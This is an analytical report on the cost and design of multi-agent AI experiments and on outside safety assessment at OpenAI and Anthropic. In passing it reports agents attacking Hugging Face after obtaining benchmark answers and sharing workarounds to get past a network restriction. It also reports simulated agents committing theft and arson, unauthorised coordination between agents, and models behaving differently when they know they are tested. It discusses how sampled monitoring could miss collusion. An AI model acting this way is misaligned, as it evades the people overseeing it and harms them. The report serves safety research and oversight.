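A public trace records what a group of agents did, but only someone who runs the agents can change one condition and see whether their behaviour changes too. In 2026 universities, start-ups and small laboratories ran their own experiments with groups of three to about 1,000 agents. Tom's Hardware's *AI created a Minecraft AI village with up to 1,000 inhabitants* describes an earlier experiment on a similar scale, Project Sid, in which the start-up Altera put up to 1,000 agents into the building game Minecraft in 2024. The agents took up trades and voted on taxes, and the experimenters had some of them spread a parody religion. Outsiders can evidently run a large group, but they find it harder to run one with the right model, a comparison group and enough repetitions.

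### Groups compared with isolated agents

SwarmWorld, by Subhadeep Pal, Fiona Wang and Markus Buehler of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has the clearest controls of the large experiments. They placed 200 identical agents on a map of 72 by 54 squares, with raw materials such as chitin, cellulose and algae, and with recurring droughts, storms and pollution. According to the Vietnamese news site Soha, the agents had one long-term task, which was to build devices that would help the environment withstand these shocks, and to write the programs that controlled them. Nobody assigned them roles. The researchers compared four conditions:

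- **Full culture:** the agents shared a world and could talk, teach, trade and edit each other's programs.
- **No communication:** the agents couldn't send messages, but they could inspect other agents' devices and copy the programs.
- **No explicit culture:** the agents couldn't copy programs either, and saw only physical changes, such as a new machine or a shrinking resource.
- **Independent search:** 100 agents each worked alone in a separate world, and the researchers took the best result on each measure.

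The researchers then removed all the agents and exposed the remaining devices to a series of disasters. The shared world without explicit culture scored 0.0446 on average, 25% higher than the best of the isolated agents, which scored 0.0356. The agents in that shared world couldn't talk to one another, so the advantage must have come from what they built in the same place. Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026), a glossary entry on the experiment, adds that most reuse of technology began when an agent looked at an existing device, and that isolated agents remained competitive at producing the single best device. Downes (2026), in *SwarmWorld*, quotes the paper's conclusion that interaction helps most when success depends on "building and maintaining a technological ecology".

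A company that blocks messages between its agents hasn't isolated them if they can still see each other's files. Experiments also cost less when agents interact by looking at nearby objects, because each agent reads the work of a few others instead of everyone's messages.

The 25% gap is hard to judge because Soha doesn't report how many worlds were averaged. If each condition ran only once or twice, chance could explain it. The shared world also had twice as many agents, although picking the best of 100 on every measure makes the isolated agents harder to beat. Neither Soha nor Envisioning reports the model, the cost or who paid.

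*Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) also compares groups of agents with isolated agents, on a search problem from theoretical physics. Groups of 5 to 48 agents reached each target hours before the isolated agents, when those reached it at all. In most groups, 50% to 87% of the links between agents, such as messages and citations of posts, occurred in the first two hours. A short run might therefore capture much of the interaction between agents.

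However, the links became rarer partly because agents used up their quotas and stopped. In a five-agent group that kept working for 18 hours, the share was 47%. Some behaviour also takes longer to appear. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so days after they had worked out how to get the benchmark's answers, so a two-hour run would have missed the attack.

### Sharing the bill among 35 laboratories

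The largest experiment of the year outside the AI companies ran from 19 August to 12 November on alphaXiv, a site where researchers discuss papers. Nearly 1,000 agents from 35 laboratories, some connected with Stanford, MIT and ETH Zurich, proposed hypotheses, ran computational experiments and reviewed each other's work. They produced 936 papers and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms. One laboratory started a journal whose authors, editors and reviewers were all agents.

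According to Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học*, each laboratory chose its own models, topics and spending limit, and supplied the computing. Each laboratory had to pay for about 27 papers on average. The press accounts give neither a total cost nor a token count, so the cost cannot be estimated the way it could for OpenAI's mathematics run.

The laboratories shared the cost, which made a large group possible but meant giving up control of the conditions. If one laboratory's agents repeated more errors than another's, the cause could be the model, the topic, the budget or the amount of human help, which the laboratories reported themselves. The agents also had little direct contact, sending about ten messages each in 12 weeks, while OpenAI's agents working on Navier–Stokes averaged about 270 each in less than four days. But the laboratories' agents read one another's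 papers, so message counts don't measure all of their influence on each other.

*Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом*, a Russian news report, describes a blind comparison in which two AI judges scored 202 of the agents' papers and similar papers by people on a ten-point scale. The agents' papers averaged higher for experimental rigour (9.02 against 7.00) and for how well the evidence supported the claims (9.32 against 7.23). People's papers averaged higher for novelty (7.45 against 7.05) and significance (7.34 against 7.04).

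But Soha reports that testing important criticisms by rerunning the code and checking the data reversed the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. These were disputed cases, so the error rate for all 936 papers may be much lower, but the figure is still a reason to distrust the judges' high marks for well-supported claims. It also matters for safety studies in which one model reads what other agents wrote, because reading costs little and rerunning an experiment is often expensive.

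The organisers published the manuscripts, code, data, reviews and messages. Another researcher could use this archive to see which agents cited a false claim and how long they took to notice it was false, without paying to run new agents.

### Conclusions drawn from one run

In October, Y Combinator Labs and Olam Labs reported on a smaller experiment in which they put 50 agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol into Minecraft for three hours and told them to build a thriving civilisation. Y Combinator Labs belongs to the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Olam Labs builds test environments for groups of agents.

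The colony's agents became extremely cautious. Berliner Zeitung's *50 KIs sollten eine Zivilisation gründen* reports that monsters killed 22 characters in the first 20 minutes. Dead characters lost their equipment but returned immediately, yet the agents remained cautious. Ámbito's *Resultado inesperado* reports that an agent called Ada told the others to stop digging and exploring and to wait in lit shelters for safe tasks. Four agents later spent 11 minutes choosing who would use a piece of fertiliser on a wheat plant.

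Ada's name came first in the directory, and 46 of the other 49 agents sent her their first direct message, although nobody had elected her. Later, an agent ate a roast chicken that Ada had thrown to someone else, and the group made a rule against throwing food. The incident changed what the whole group talked about. The English word for throwing appeared in 7 messages before it and 125 after it, and 85 of those later messages were warnings.

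According to PlayGround.ru's *Ученые поручили 50 агентам ИИ построить цивилизацию в Minecraft*, the researchers concluded that models under threat tend to become overly cautious and collectively paralyzed unless someone outside keeps guiding them. One colony can't support a claim that general, because the group might have gone on exploring if the first night had killed two characters instead of 22.

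Cost probably isn't preventing a better test. The press accounts give no cost or token count, but the run used 50 agents for three hours, or 150 agent-hours. The software is free to download, and at the OpenClaw rates of $100 to $200 per agent-day, repeating the run would cost roughly $600 to $1,250. Agents in a game may call the model more often than coding agents do, so the cost could be several times higher. Twenty runs with the directory in its original order and twenty with the names shuffled would cost $25,000 to $50,000 at the same rates, about as much as HAL. Comparing the two sets would show whether being first on a list is enough to make an agent the leader.

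The same researchers did repeat one of their contests. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* reports that GPT teams beat Claude teams in six of seven games of Mindustry, a strategy game. Evenly matched teams would produce a result at least that lopsided one time in eight, so the GPT teams may be better, but seven games don't prove it. In another game, a software fault stopped the agents from breaking blocks. The GPT agents diagnosed it and shared workarounds, while several Claude agents concluded that breaking blocks was impossible. Sharing workarounds is useful in a game, but the agents on the German wiki also did it to get past a network restriction.

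*Emergence World* (2026) presents another experiment, this one aimed directly at safety. Agents live for weeks in a simulated town so that researchers can study whether their behaviour drifts and whether models from different companies influence each other. Emergence AI, a New York company, ran five copies of the town for 15 days. Four copies each used a single model, and the fifth used a mix of them. Agents needed energy to survive, and they could earn it peacefully or turn to theft and arson. The results below come from Antena 3's *Un experiment șocant arată cum agenții AI se îndrăgostesc* and Origo's *Elszabadult az MI* (2026).

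| Model in the town | Recorded crimes | What happened to the town |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | None | Remained stable, with almost no dissent in its votes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crime was still rising |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2 | All agents died within seven days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Over 100 assaults, six arsons and dozens of attempted thefts | All ten agents died within four days |
| Mixed | Some violent acts by Claude agents | – |

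The towns lasted for different lengths of time, so the totals need some adjustment. If each had ten agents, the Gemini town had about 4.6 crimes per agent-day, and the Grok town had at least 2.6 from assaults and arson alone. GPT-5 Mini's count was low partly because its agents did too little even to keep themselves alive.

The most important result is that Claude agents committed no crimes when they lived only with each other but committed some violent acts when they lived with other models. If that holds up, testing a model only with copies of itself will underestimate how badly it behaves among other models. But Emergence AI ran each town only once, and a second all-Claude town might have had a few crimes. The company also argues that autonomous systems need formally verified safeguards, which may be right, but its experiment compared models and didn't test safeguards.

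### How researchers make groups cheaper

Three of the models in Emergence World (Flash, Fast and Mini) were cheaper versions of their makers' main products. Using such models as proxies saves more money than any other measure. At the prices given in the first section for a 500-step agent, $2,200 pays for the input of 1,000 agents on GPT-6 Luna or ten on GPT-6 Astra.

Nobody can switch off an open-weight model, as OpenAI did with the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, or replace it with a newer version under the same name. Researchers who run one on their own machines also avoid rate limits. But open-weight models aren't always cheaper per token. Doubleword, a company that hosts them, advertises a security audit in which a group of Kimi K2.6 agents used 5.6 million tokens for about $6.70, or about $1.20 per million. It projects that a single Claude Opus agent would have needed 300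 million tokens and $300, or $1 per million.

Those figures come to about $1.20 per million tokens for the Kimi group and $1 for the Opus agent, whose input came mostly from the cache. The group was cheap because each agent saw only its own part of the code and discarded its notes afterwards. A safety researcher who wants agents to influence one another would lose part of that saving. At Doubleword's rate of $0.95 per million input tokens, the 500-step agent would cost about $119 without a cache discount, compared with $27 on Opus 5.5 with a cache discount.

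Limiting agents' memory also reduces cost. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) gave groups of three agents no memory beyond the current turn. The agents could send messages and write to a shared text store that gradually decayed, so text lasted only if they kept rewriting it. Cost then rises in proportion to the number of turns rather than its square. If an agent reads 2,000 tokens per turn, it reads a million tokens over 500 turns instead of 125 million.

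Jones and Hauert, of the University of Bristol, ran many groups of agents with different combinations of models. The agents reliably divided up roles, agreed on rules for working together and invented myths. These repeated results are better evidence of a recurring pattern than one spectacular run, but commercial agents usually keep long histories and may not depend on shared notes as these agents did.

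Researchers can also mix expensive and cheap agents. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes how the coding company Cursor had groups of agents rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. The job cost $10,565 when GPT-5.5 did everything and $1,339 when Claude Opus 4.8 planned the work and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 carried it out. Both groups eventually passed every test.

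A safety experiment could use this idea by putting one frontier agent among 99 cheap ones. If the frontier agent ran on Astra and the rest on Luna, the input for 500 steps would cost about $440, compared with $22,000 for 100 Astra agents. The experiment would show how a frontier agent responds to a crowd of cheaper agents, for example when they have started to cheat, but not how a crowd of frontier agents behaves.

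### Whether a cheap group predicts an expensive one

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, part of a call for research proposals, describes this problem as a trade-off between scalability and fidelity. The foundation wants environments where researchers can study populations of frontier agents over long periods, with realistic tools, memory and means of communication. The environments should also be reproducible and safe, and it should be clear when their results apply to the real world. The foundation would fund work on using "smaller, distilled models" as faithful proxies. A distilled model learns to imitate a larger one from examples of its output. It may not imitate behaviour missing from those examples, and AI companies hold most of the transcripts of large groups of agents.

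Groups of cheap models should be a good guide to groups of expensive ones when behaviour depends on how the group is arranged. Ada probably became leader because of the directory, and researchers could test that with almost any model that can send a message. They could do 100 runs on Luna for the price of one on Astra and learn which arrangements affect behaviour. Jones and Hauert found patterns that recurred across models, which supports this view.

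Small groups can also reveal how an idea would spread in a large one, if researchers measure the right thing. Let *c* be the chance that an agent adopts and reposts a bad idea after reading it, and let *k* be the number of agents that read each post. One adopter then produces on average

R = k × c

new adopters. The idea tends to die out if R is below 1 and can spread widely if it is above 1. Suppose *c* is 5%. In a group of ten where everyone reads everything, *k* is 9 and R is 0.45. In a group of 1,000, *k* is 999 and R starts at about 50. A researcher who only watched ten agents for an outbreak would usually see nothing and might wrongly conclude that large groups are safe.

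A better method is to plant the idea in 50 groups of ten and count how many of the 450 other agents adopt it after reading the planted post. If *c* is 5%, about 22 will adopt it. The resulting estimate of *c* would be accurate to within about two percentage points if the readers act independently. The input for 500 steps would cost about $1,100 on Luna, $13,500 on Opus 5.5 or $110,000 on Astra.

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that *c* stays the same as the group grows. One agent in the Hugging Face case gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue. An agent that sees 300 others breaking a rule may be more likely to join in than one that sees three, and an experiment with only ten agents can't test this. Researchers could simulate a large group by filling a message board with invented posts from hundreds of agents, though a capable model might notice that the posts are fake.

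The choice of model is a bigger problem. In Emergence World, changing the model raised the number of crimes from 2 to 683. Lin had wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol for the SQLite test, but it produced "runaway spirals unlike anything the other models produced", so the team went back to GPT-5.5. Lin thinks Sol takes emphasised wording more literally, but nobody could have predicted the spirals from the older models' behaviour.

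A proxy may also lack the skill the behaviour requires. If a model can't break into a server, running a thousand copies of it won't show whether a stronger model would break into one.

Two groups of agents can do equally well on a task and still behave very differently while doing it, so a proxy has to match the behaviour being studied. With Claude Fable 5 planning and Composer 2.5 doing the work, Cursor's old and new scaffolds both produced a database that passed every test, but one database had 64,305 lines of engine code and the other had 9,908. In a run with Grok 4.5, the old scaffold led to more than 70,000 conflicting edits in under two hours, while the new one led to fewer than 1,000 in four hours.

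OpenAI trains its models to work together, which widens the gap, but at least one open-weight model has had some training of this kind. Doubleword notes that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, trained Kimi K2.5 to create helper agents and give them tasks. Kimi K2.5 therefore learned to delegate, whereas OpenAI's models learned to work towards shared goals.

On this evidence, researchers can use groups of cheap models to find causes worth testing, but they shouldn't use them to declare a group of frontier models safe. If a hundred Luna groups spread a harmful idea under one arrangement but not another, researchers have a good reason to test both arrangements with Astra. However, a group of Astra agents might spread the idea even if none of the Luna groups did.

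### A test of the proxies

Researchers could settle much of this by using smaller, cheaper groups to predict how a large group of frontier agents will behave, publishing the prediction, and then running the large group. The table gives the input cost of one run in which each agent takes 500 steps and messages add little to its history.

| Number of agents | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
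| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | $22 | $270 | $2,200 |
| 100 | $220 | $2,700 | $22,000 |
| 1,000 | $2,200 | $27,000 | $220,000 |

Five runs at every size on Luna would cost about $12,000. Five runs with 10 Astra agents and five with 100 would add $121,000, and one run with 1,000 would bring the total to about $350,000. That total is less than the value of the credits OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators.

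If the large run fell far outside the predicted range, researchers would know they can't rely on small groups to predict that behaviour. If it fell inside, the method would have passed one test. They could also learn which substitution made a prediction fail, since small Astra groups might predict the large run well even if Luna groups didn't.

If cached tokens count in full towards the highest rate limit OpenAI lists for Astra, 1,000 agents with histories of 500,000 tokens each could take only one step per agent about every 12 minutes. If the cache expired during those pauses, the experiment could cost several times as much.

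### What falling prices will change

Gundlach and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that the price of a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. If that continues, a run that costs $400,000 today will cost $40,000 to $80,000 in a year. The waiting time until a research group can afford an experiment is

log(cost today / budget) / log(yearly price fall)

For a run as expensive as the $7.8 million estimate for Navier–Stokes and a budget of $100,000, that is between 1.9 and 2.7 years.

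Running frontier benchmarks has become more expensive even as a given level of capability has become cheaper, as shown by the move from HAL to the longer tasks set by Li and colleagues. Falling prices will therefore let outsiders repeat experiments only after the frontier has moved on.

Longer tasks quickly use up the savings from lower prices. The amount an agent reads grows with the square of the number of steps, so a tenfold price cut pays for only about three times as many steps. In a group where every agent reads every other agent's messages, the same cut pays for about three times as many agents. Researchers who want both longer runs and larger groups have to divide the saving between the two.

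Much of the fall in the price of a given level of capability comes from newer, cheaper models that match an older one on tests. A researcher who waits two years to repeat the Navier–Stokes run for less money will probably use one of these newer models, and would have to show that groups of its agents behave like the original agents.

Open-weight models also involve a delay, because their developers first have to catch up with the closed frontier. With a delay of six months, for example, outsiders would have to wait until January 2027 for a model as capable as the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Benchmarks for single agents may underestimate the delay for many-agent experiments, since an open-weight model can catch up at coding or mathematics without having had the same training in working with others.

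## Who pays for outside checks

Researchers who can't wait for open-weight models to catch up need access to frontier models and money to run them. AI companies can supply both, but donors and governments can supply only the money because they don't own the models. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed, on quite different terms, to let outside assessors work inside the company.

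Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the first promise in an essay on 12 September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then said that evaluators there would get "employee-like access". Such access could remove list prices and rate limits, two of the main obstacles to large experiments.

### OpenAI's four agreements

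On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo evaluates models for safety risks, and Goodfire builds tools for analysing what happens inside them. Mowshowitz quotes the main terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Apollo is sending six people for four months to assess four claims: that training didn't give models a reason to subvert their developers' control, that models don't subvert it in demanding tests, that they haven't tried to during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt. If all six work full time, they will put in about 500 working days in total, compared with 18 for the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

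METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a trained model behaves as its developers intend. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

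OpenAI promised Apollo and Transluce "the tools and compute needed to conduct independent testing" but didn't set an amount. Reading the Hugging Face transcripts used about $400,000 of credits. Comparing two conditions, with five four-day runs of 1,000 agents for each, would cost at least $4 million at list price. OpenAI could reasonably decide that the first sum was needed and the second was excessive. A fixed allowance, in tokens or agent-days, would let the assessors choose their own experiments without defending each one to the company they are assessing.

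OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

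Under this rule, Apollo could have to run an experiment to establish something it has already been told. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that agents break more rules in groups of 1,000 than in groups of ten. If OpenAI won't confirm this and has no records that show it, Apollo would have to test groups of both sizes, using computing that OpenAI provides.

Transluce can't publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was one of these, so a similar finding by Transluce might never reach the public.

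### How far this falls short of METR's proposal

In October, METR set out what an outside assessment of alignment should involve. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes the proposal as a way to work out the worst plausible outcomes of a company's agents. METR wanted assessors to have similar access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools. It also asked for private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

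OpenAI's agreement with METR covers a single training run. The company acknowledged in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than METR's proposal, which called for a broad survey of misalignment. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, giving the Hugging Face attack as an example.

Access to staff is limited too. Only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Sydney Von Arx in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Von Arx is one of the researchers who published the agents' wiki posts. Apollo has a list of approved staff. If anyone else contacts its team, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they might learn what staff worry about and which questions to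 ask.

Employees may be cautious even when they have permission to talk. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on the Hugging Face report, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration. He thinks this could discourage others, whether or not the dismissals were justified. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalls asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" after hearing auditors negotiate for small improvements in access when Altman had already promised them far more.

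OpenAI responds that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet. It told the American broadcaster NPR that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time, and that they can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the list and request official statements about things they have heard informally. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the resources OpenAI offers include source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs.

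Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements as a first step but says they don't meet Altman's pledge, and he is right on both points. Apollo will have far more time than the Hugging Face investigators had. But an employee could normally follow a question from one training run to another and ask a colleague about it without getting approval first.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of the research teams. A company has good reason to check who it lets into its systems. That power becomes a problem if the company can also use it to reject a critic, so an assessor should at least be free to report such a rejection.

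### Anthropic's arrangements

METR has more freedom at Anthropic. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, CNA reports. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, but METR can object to them publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

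These terms took some negotiation. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published because they feared trade secrets would leak. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

Few other evaluators will get the same deal. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. In the lowest, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR is in the top tier, which adds employee-like access.

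Anthropic's largest financial commitment is to the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will run the work. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* lists the tasks as trying to provoke bad behaviour, assessing alignment and testing safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly, while METR was to use its own funding.

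The two companies' combined minimum comes to $400 million a year, enough to pay for 100 of the $4 million comparisons described above. But the companies describe it as an investment in evaluation capacity, and most of it may go to staff and ordinary business testing.

| Arrangement | What the assessor studies | Who pays | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | OpenAI provides computing | Two reports, with possible redactions |
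| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI provides agreed resources; METR takes no fee | – |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | OpenAI provides computing | No public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs and model internals | – | Some findings; main audience is OpenAI's staff |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | METR uses its own funding | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can contest |
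| Accenture at Anthropic | Bad behaviour, alignment and safeguards | Anthropic | More limited rights than METR's |

Even METR's access may be of limited use with so few people. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell points out that large banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of procedure. He expects METR's six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. The Hugging Face investigators had the same problem on a smaller scale, since they commissioned more analysis than three people could read.

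### Whether anyone will study groups of agents

None of OpenAI's four agreements is explicitly about groups of agents, although three could lead assessors to the topic. Apollo will ask whether models attempted subversion during internal use, and some of those attempts may have involved several agents. METR may find cooperation in the training run, since OpenAI has said that agents used unauthorised message boards during training from May. But METR's access consists of "sampling" the run's records, and depending on how it samples, it could miss agents working as a group.

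If METR sampled a fraction *f* of the agents at random, it would have both sides of only f² of two-agent exchanges. With 30% of the agents, it would have both sides of 9% of those exchanges, and every participant's transcript for only about one in 400 five-agent projects (0.3⁵). The Hugging Face investigators couldn't reconstruct the largest joint projects until they had transcripts from nearly all the agents on the message board. METR would do better to choose a few whole groups and read every member's transcript. It is free to set priorities, so it should be able to do this if OpenAI's records show which agents could reach one another.

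Transluce could examine the one relevant test that OpenAI describes. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists "unauthorized coordination" among the behaviours its GPT-6.2 tests cover, and describes it as an agent carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents. This behaviour is cheap to measure because the test needs only one real agent and the experimenters can write the requests themselves. The result resembles *c* in the previous section, the chance that an agent adopts a bad idea after reading it, and may also change as a group grows.

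A model may also notice that it is being tested. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about the purpose of a test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This surprised OpenAI, since a model might be expected to behave better when it thinks it is being watched. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests helped compare models but didn't predict how often a given model would ignore a warning.

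METR's position at Anthropic may suit research on groups of agents better, because METR can study incidents and practices as well as models. Whether it can run a thousand agents of its own depends on how much computing power Anthropic lets it use.

More access wouldn't solve every problem. Mother Jones quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, saying that researchers lack "good approaches for understanding/overseeing the activity and aims of AI" when many agents work together. The Decoder reports that METR's July proposal for investigating incidents includes asking whether different instances of a model colluded, but someone still has to develop reliable ways to answer that question.

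### What donations buy

METR can afford to work at Anthropic without payment because donors support it. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR secured commitments of about $71 million over six months. Its website lists supporters including the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and several pooled funds. METR refuses money from AI companies and can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies, but it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from the companies.

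METR could pay for some of those tokens. The $400,000 of credits used in the Hugging Face investigation equals 0.6% of the $71 million in commitments. One investigation of that size every month would cost $4.8 million a year, or about 7% of the commitments. If METR worked at the same intensity for all 250 working days in a year, it would use nearly $17 million worth of tokens.

Salaries could cost as much. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, told Business Insider that it was short of talent rather than money. METR then had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. Paying all 35 that much, which it almost certainly doesn't do, would cost $17.6 million a year. At that rate, the commitments would cover about two years of salaries and continuous token use, not counting rent or any large experiment.

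METR could therefore afford to buy its own tokens and depend less on the companies, at least for investigations that consist mainly of reading. Running large groups of agents is much more expensive. The whole $71 million would pay for only 17 of the $4 million comparisons, even if none of it went to staff.

Most research groups have much smaller budgets. Epoch AI's *Funders* reports that in July 2026 the grantmaker Coefficient Giving gave Epoch, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, $600,000 for its compute budget. The table shows the number of complete four-day runs that awards of different sizes would buy at the $100 to $200 per agent-day estimated from the OpenClaw bill.

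| Award | Runs of 10 agents | Runs of 100 agents | Runs of 1,000 agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10,000 | 1–2 | 0 | 0 |
| $100,000 | 12–25 | 1–2 | 0 |
| $600,000 | 75–150 | 7–15 | 0–1 |
| $4 million | 500–1,000 | 50–100 | 5–10 |

A grant the size of Epoch's would pay for at most one run with 1,000 agents, and a single run can't show how often an outcome occurs. The same grant would pay for at least three 100-agent runs under each of two conditions. It would also cover the $350,000 test described in the previous section, which uses small groups to predict what a large group of Astra agents will do. Funders who want to know whether cheap experiments can be trusted would learn more from that test than from a single large run.

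A donor could do more by funding something that many groups can use. The Cooperative AI Foundation takes this approach in its call for shared test environments, since a good environment saves later research teams the cost of building their own.

### Public money without a right of access

Governments already contribute in small ways. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is one of METR's funders, and METR earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. Anthropic has said that funding for embedded evaluation should eventually come from "pooled or government sources".

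Researchers who receive a public award of time on a shared supercomputer can use it to run open-weight models, but not Astra, because OpenAI doesn't release Astra's weights. A cash grant would let them buy access to Astra by the token, but only on the terms OpenAI offers its customers.

AISI also tests models itself, but it wasn't able to test the released version of GPT-5.5 properly, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A bigger budget wouldn't solve this problem. OpenAI said outside testing had confirmed that the released version blocked every verified serious method of getting round its cyber safeguards. Transformer concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked.

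OpenAI says its new agreements support its commitment to independent assessment under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but the accord is voluntary. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an article in the advocacy newsletter secureainow, calls on Congress to require outside assessments. It compares AI with nuclear power, where the United States gave a regulator authority to inspect plants and see proprietary information without waiting for a meltdown. The article proposes that assessors return periodically and look at the whole company, as METR did in its pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

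A law would have to cover computing as well as documents to help with many-agent research. A right to demand records wouldn't give an inspector access to the model, or money for the repeated runs needed to learn how often a group like the one in the Hugging Face attack forms. Unless the law made someone responsible for paying for those runs, companies could comply fully and the frequency would still be unknown.

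If companies had to pay for outside checks, they would want a limit on how much computing an inspector could demand, but legislators can't know in advance how many agents a future investigation will need. Legislators could set the allowance as a share of what the company spends on its own large runs, so that it grows with them. For example, if OpenAI had owed outside researchers 5% of the computing behind its Navier–Stokes run, estimated at $7.8 million at list price, they would have received $390,000 worth, enough for one four-day run with nearly 1,000 agents.

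### Depending on company credits

Until such a law exists, many independent researchers will have to decide whether to accept free use of the models they study. The best reason to accept is that the company may be the only source of the access they need. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had access to the most capable internal models of all four participating companies, including their raw reasoning, which no customer could have bought. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI also raised the rate limit tenfold and switched off safety filters that had obstructed the analysis.

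Credits also cost the company less than their face value. If serving a model costs half its list price, $400,000 of credits costs the company $200,000 to provide, and less if the machines would otherwise be idle. A donor replacing the credits would have to pay the full $400,000, much of which would go to the AI company anyway.

Barnes has written that several frontier companies give METR free access for research even when it isn't evaluating one of their models. This generosity deepens METR's dependence on them. A company that disliked one of METR's reports could, without giving a reason, end free access that METR uses for unrelated work.

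*Clarifying METR's auditing role*, which predates the 2026 agreements, says that companies had given METR compute credits and some non-public access, but that METR had no formal arrangements or access commitments. The 2026 agreements are an improvement, although OpenAI's are short pilots that the company can decline to renew.

Companies can also set conditions on what researchers publish. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, so readers knew that OpenAI might have influenced the text, but they could not see what, if anything, it had changed.

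Access can also affect what researchers choose to study. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 risk assessments, 19 of which METR carried out in partnership with companies. The other three, all from 2025, examined models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. A company that refuses to cooperate and keeps its weights private may therefore receive less scrutiny than one that cooperates, which seems unfair.

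More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter in September setting minimum conditions for evaluators' independence. According to The Straits Times, they want evaluators not to be part of frontier AI companies, answer to them, do other significant business with them, or accept any payment or reward that depends on what the evaluators find. These conditions wouldn't rule out a fixed fee or free tokens.

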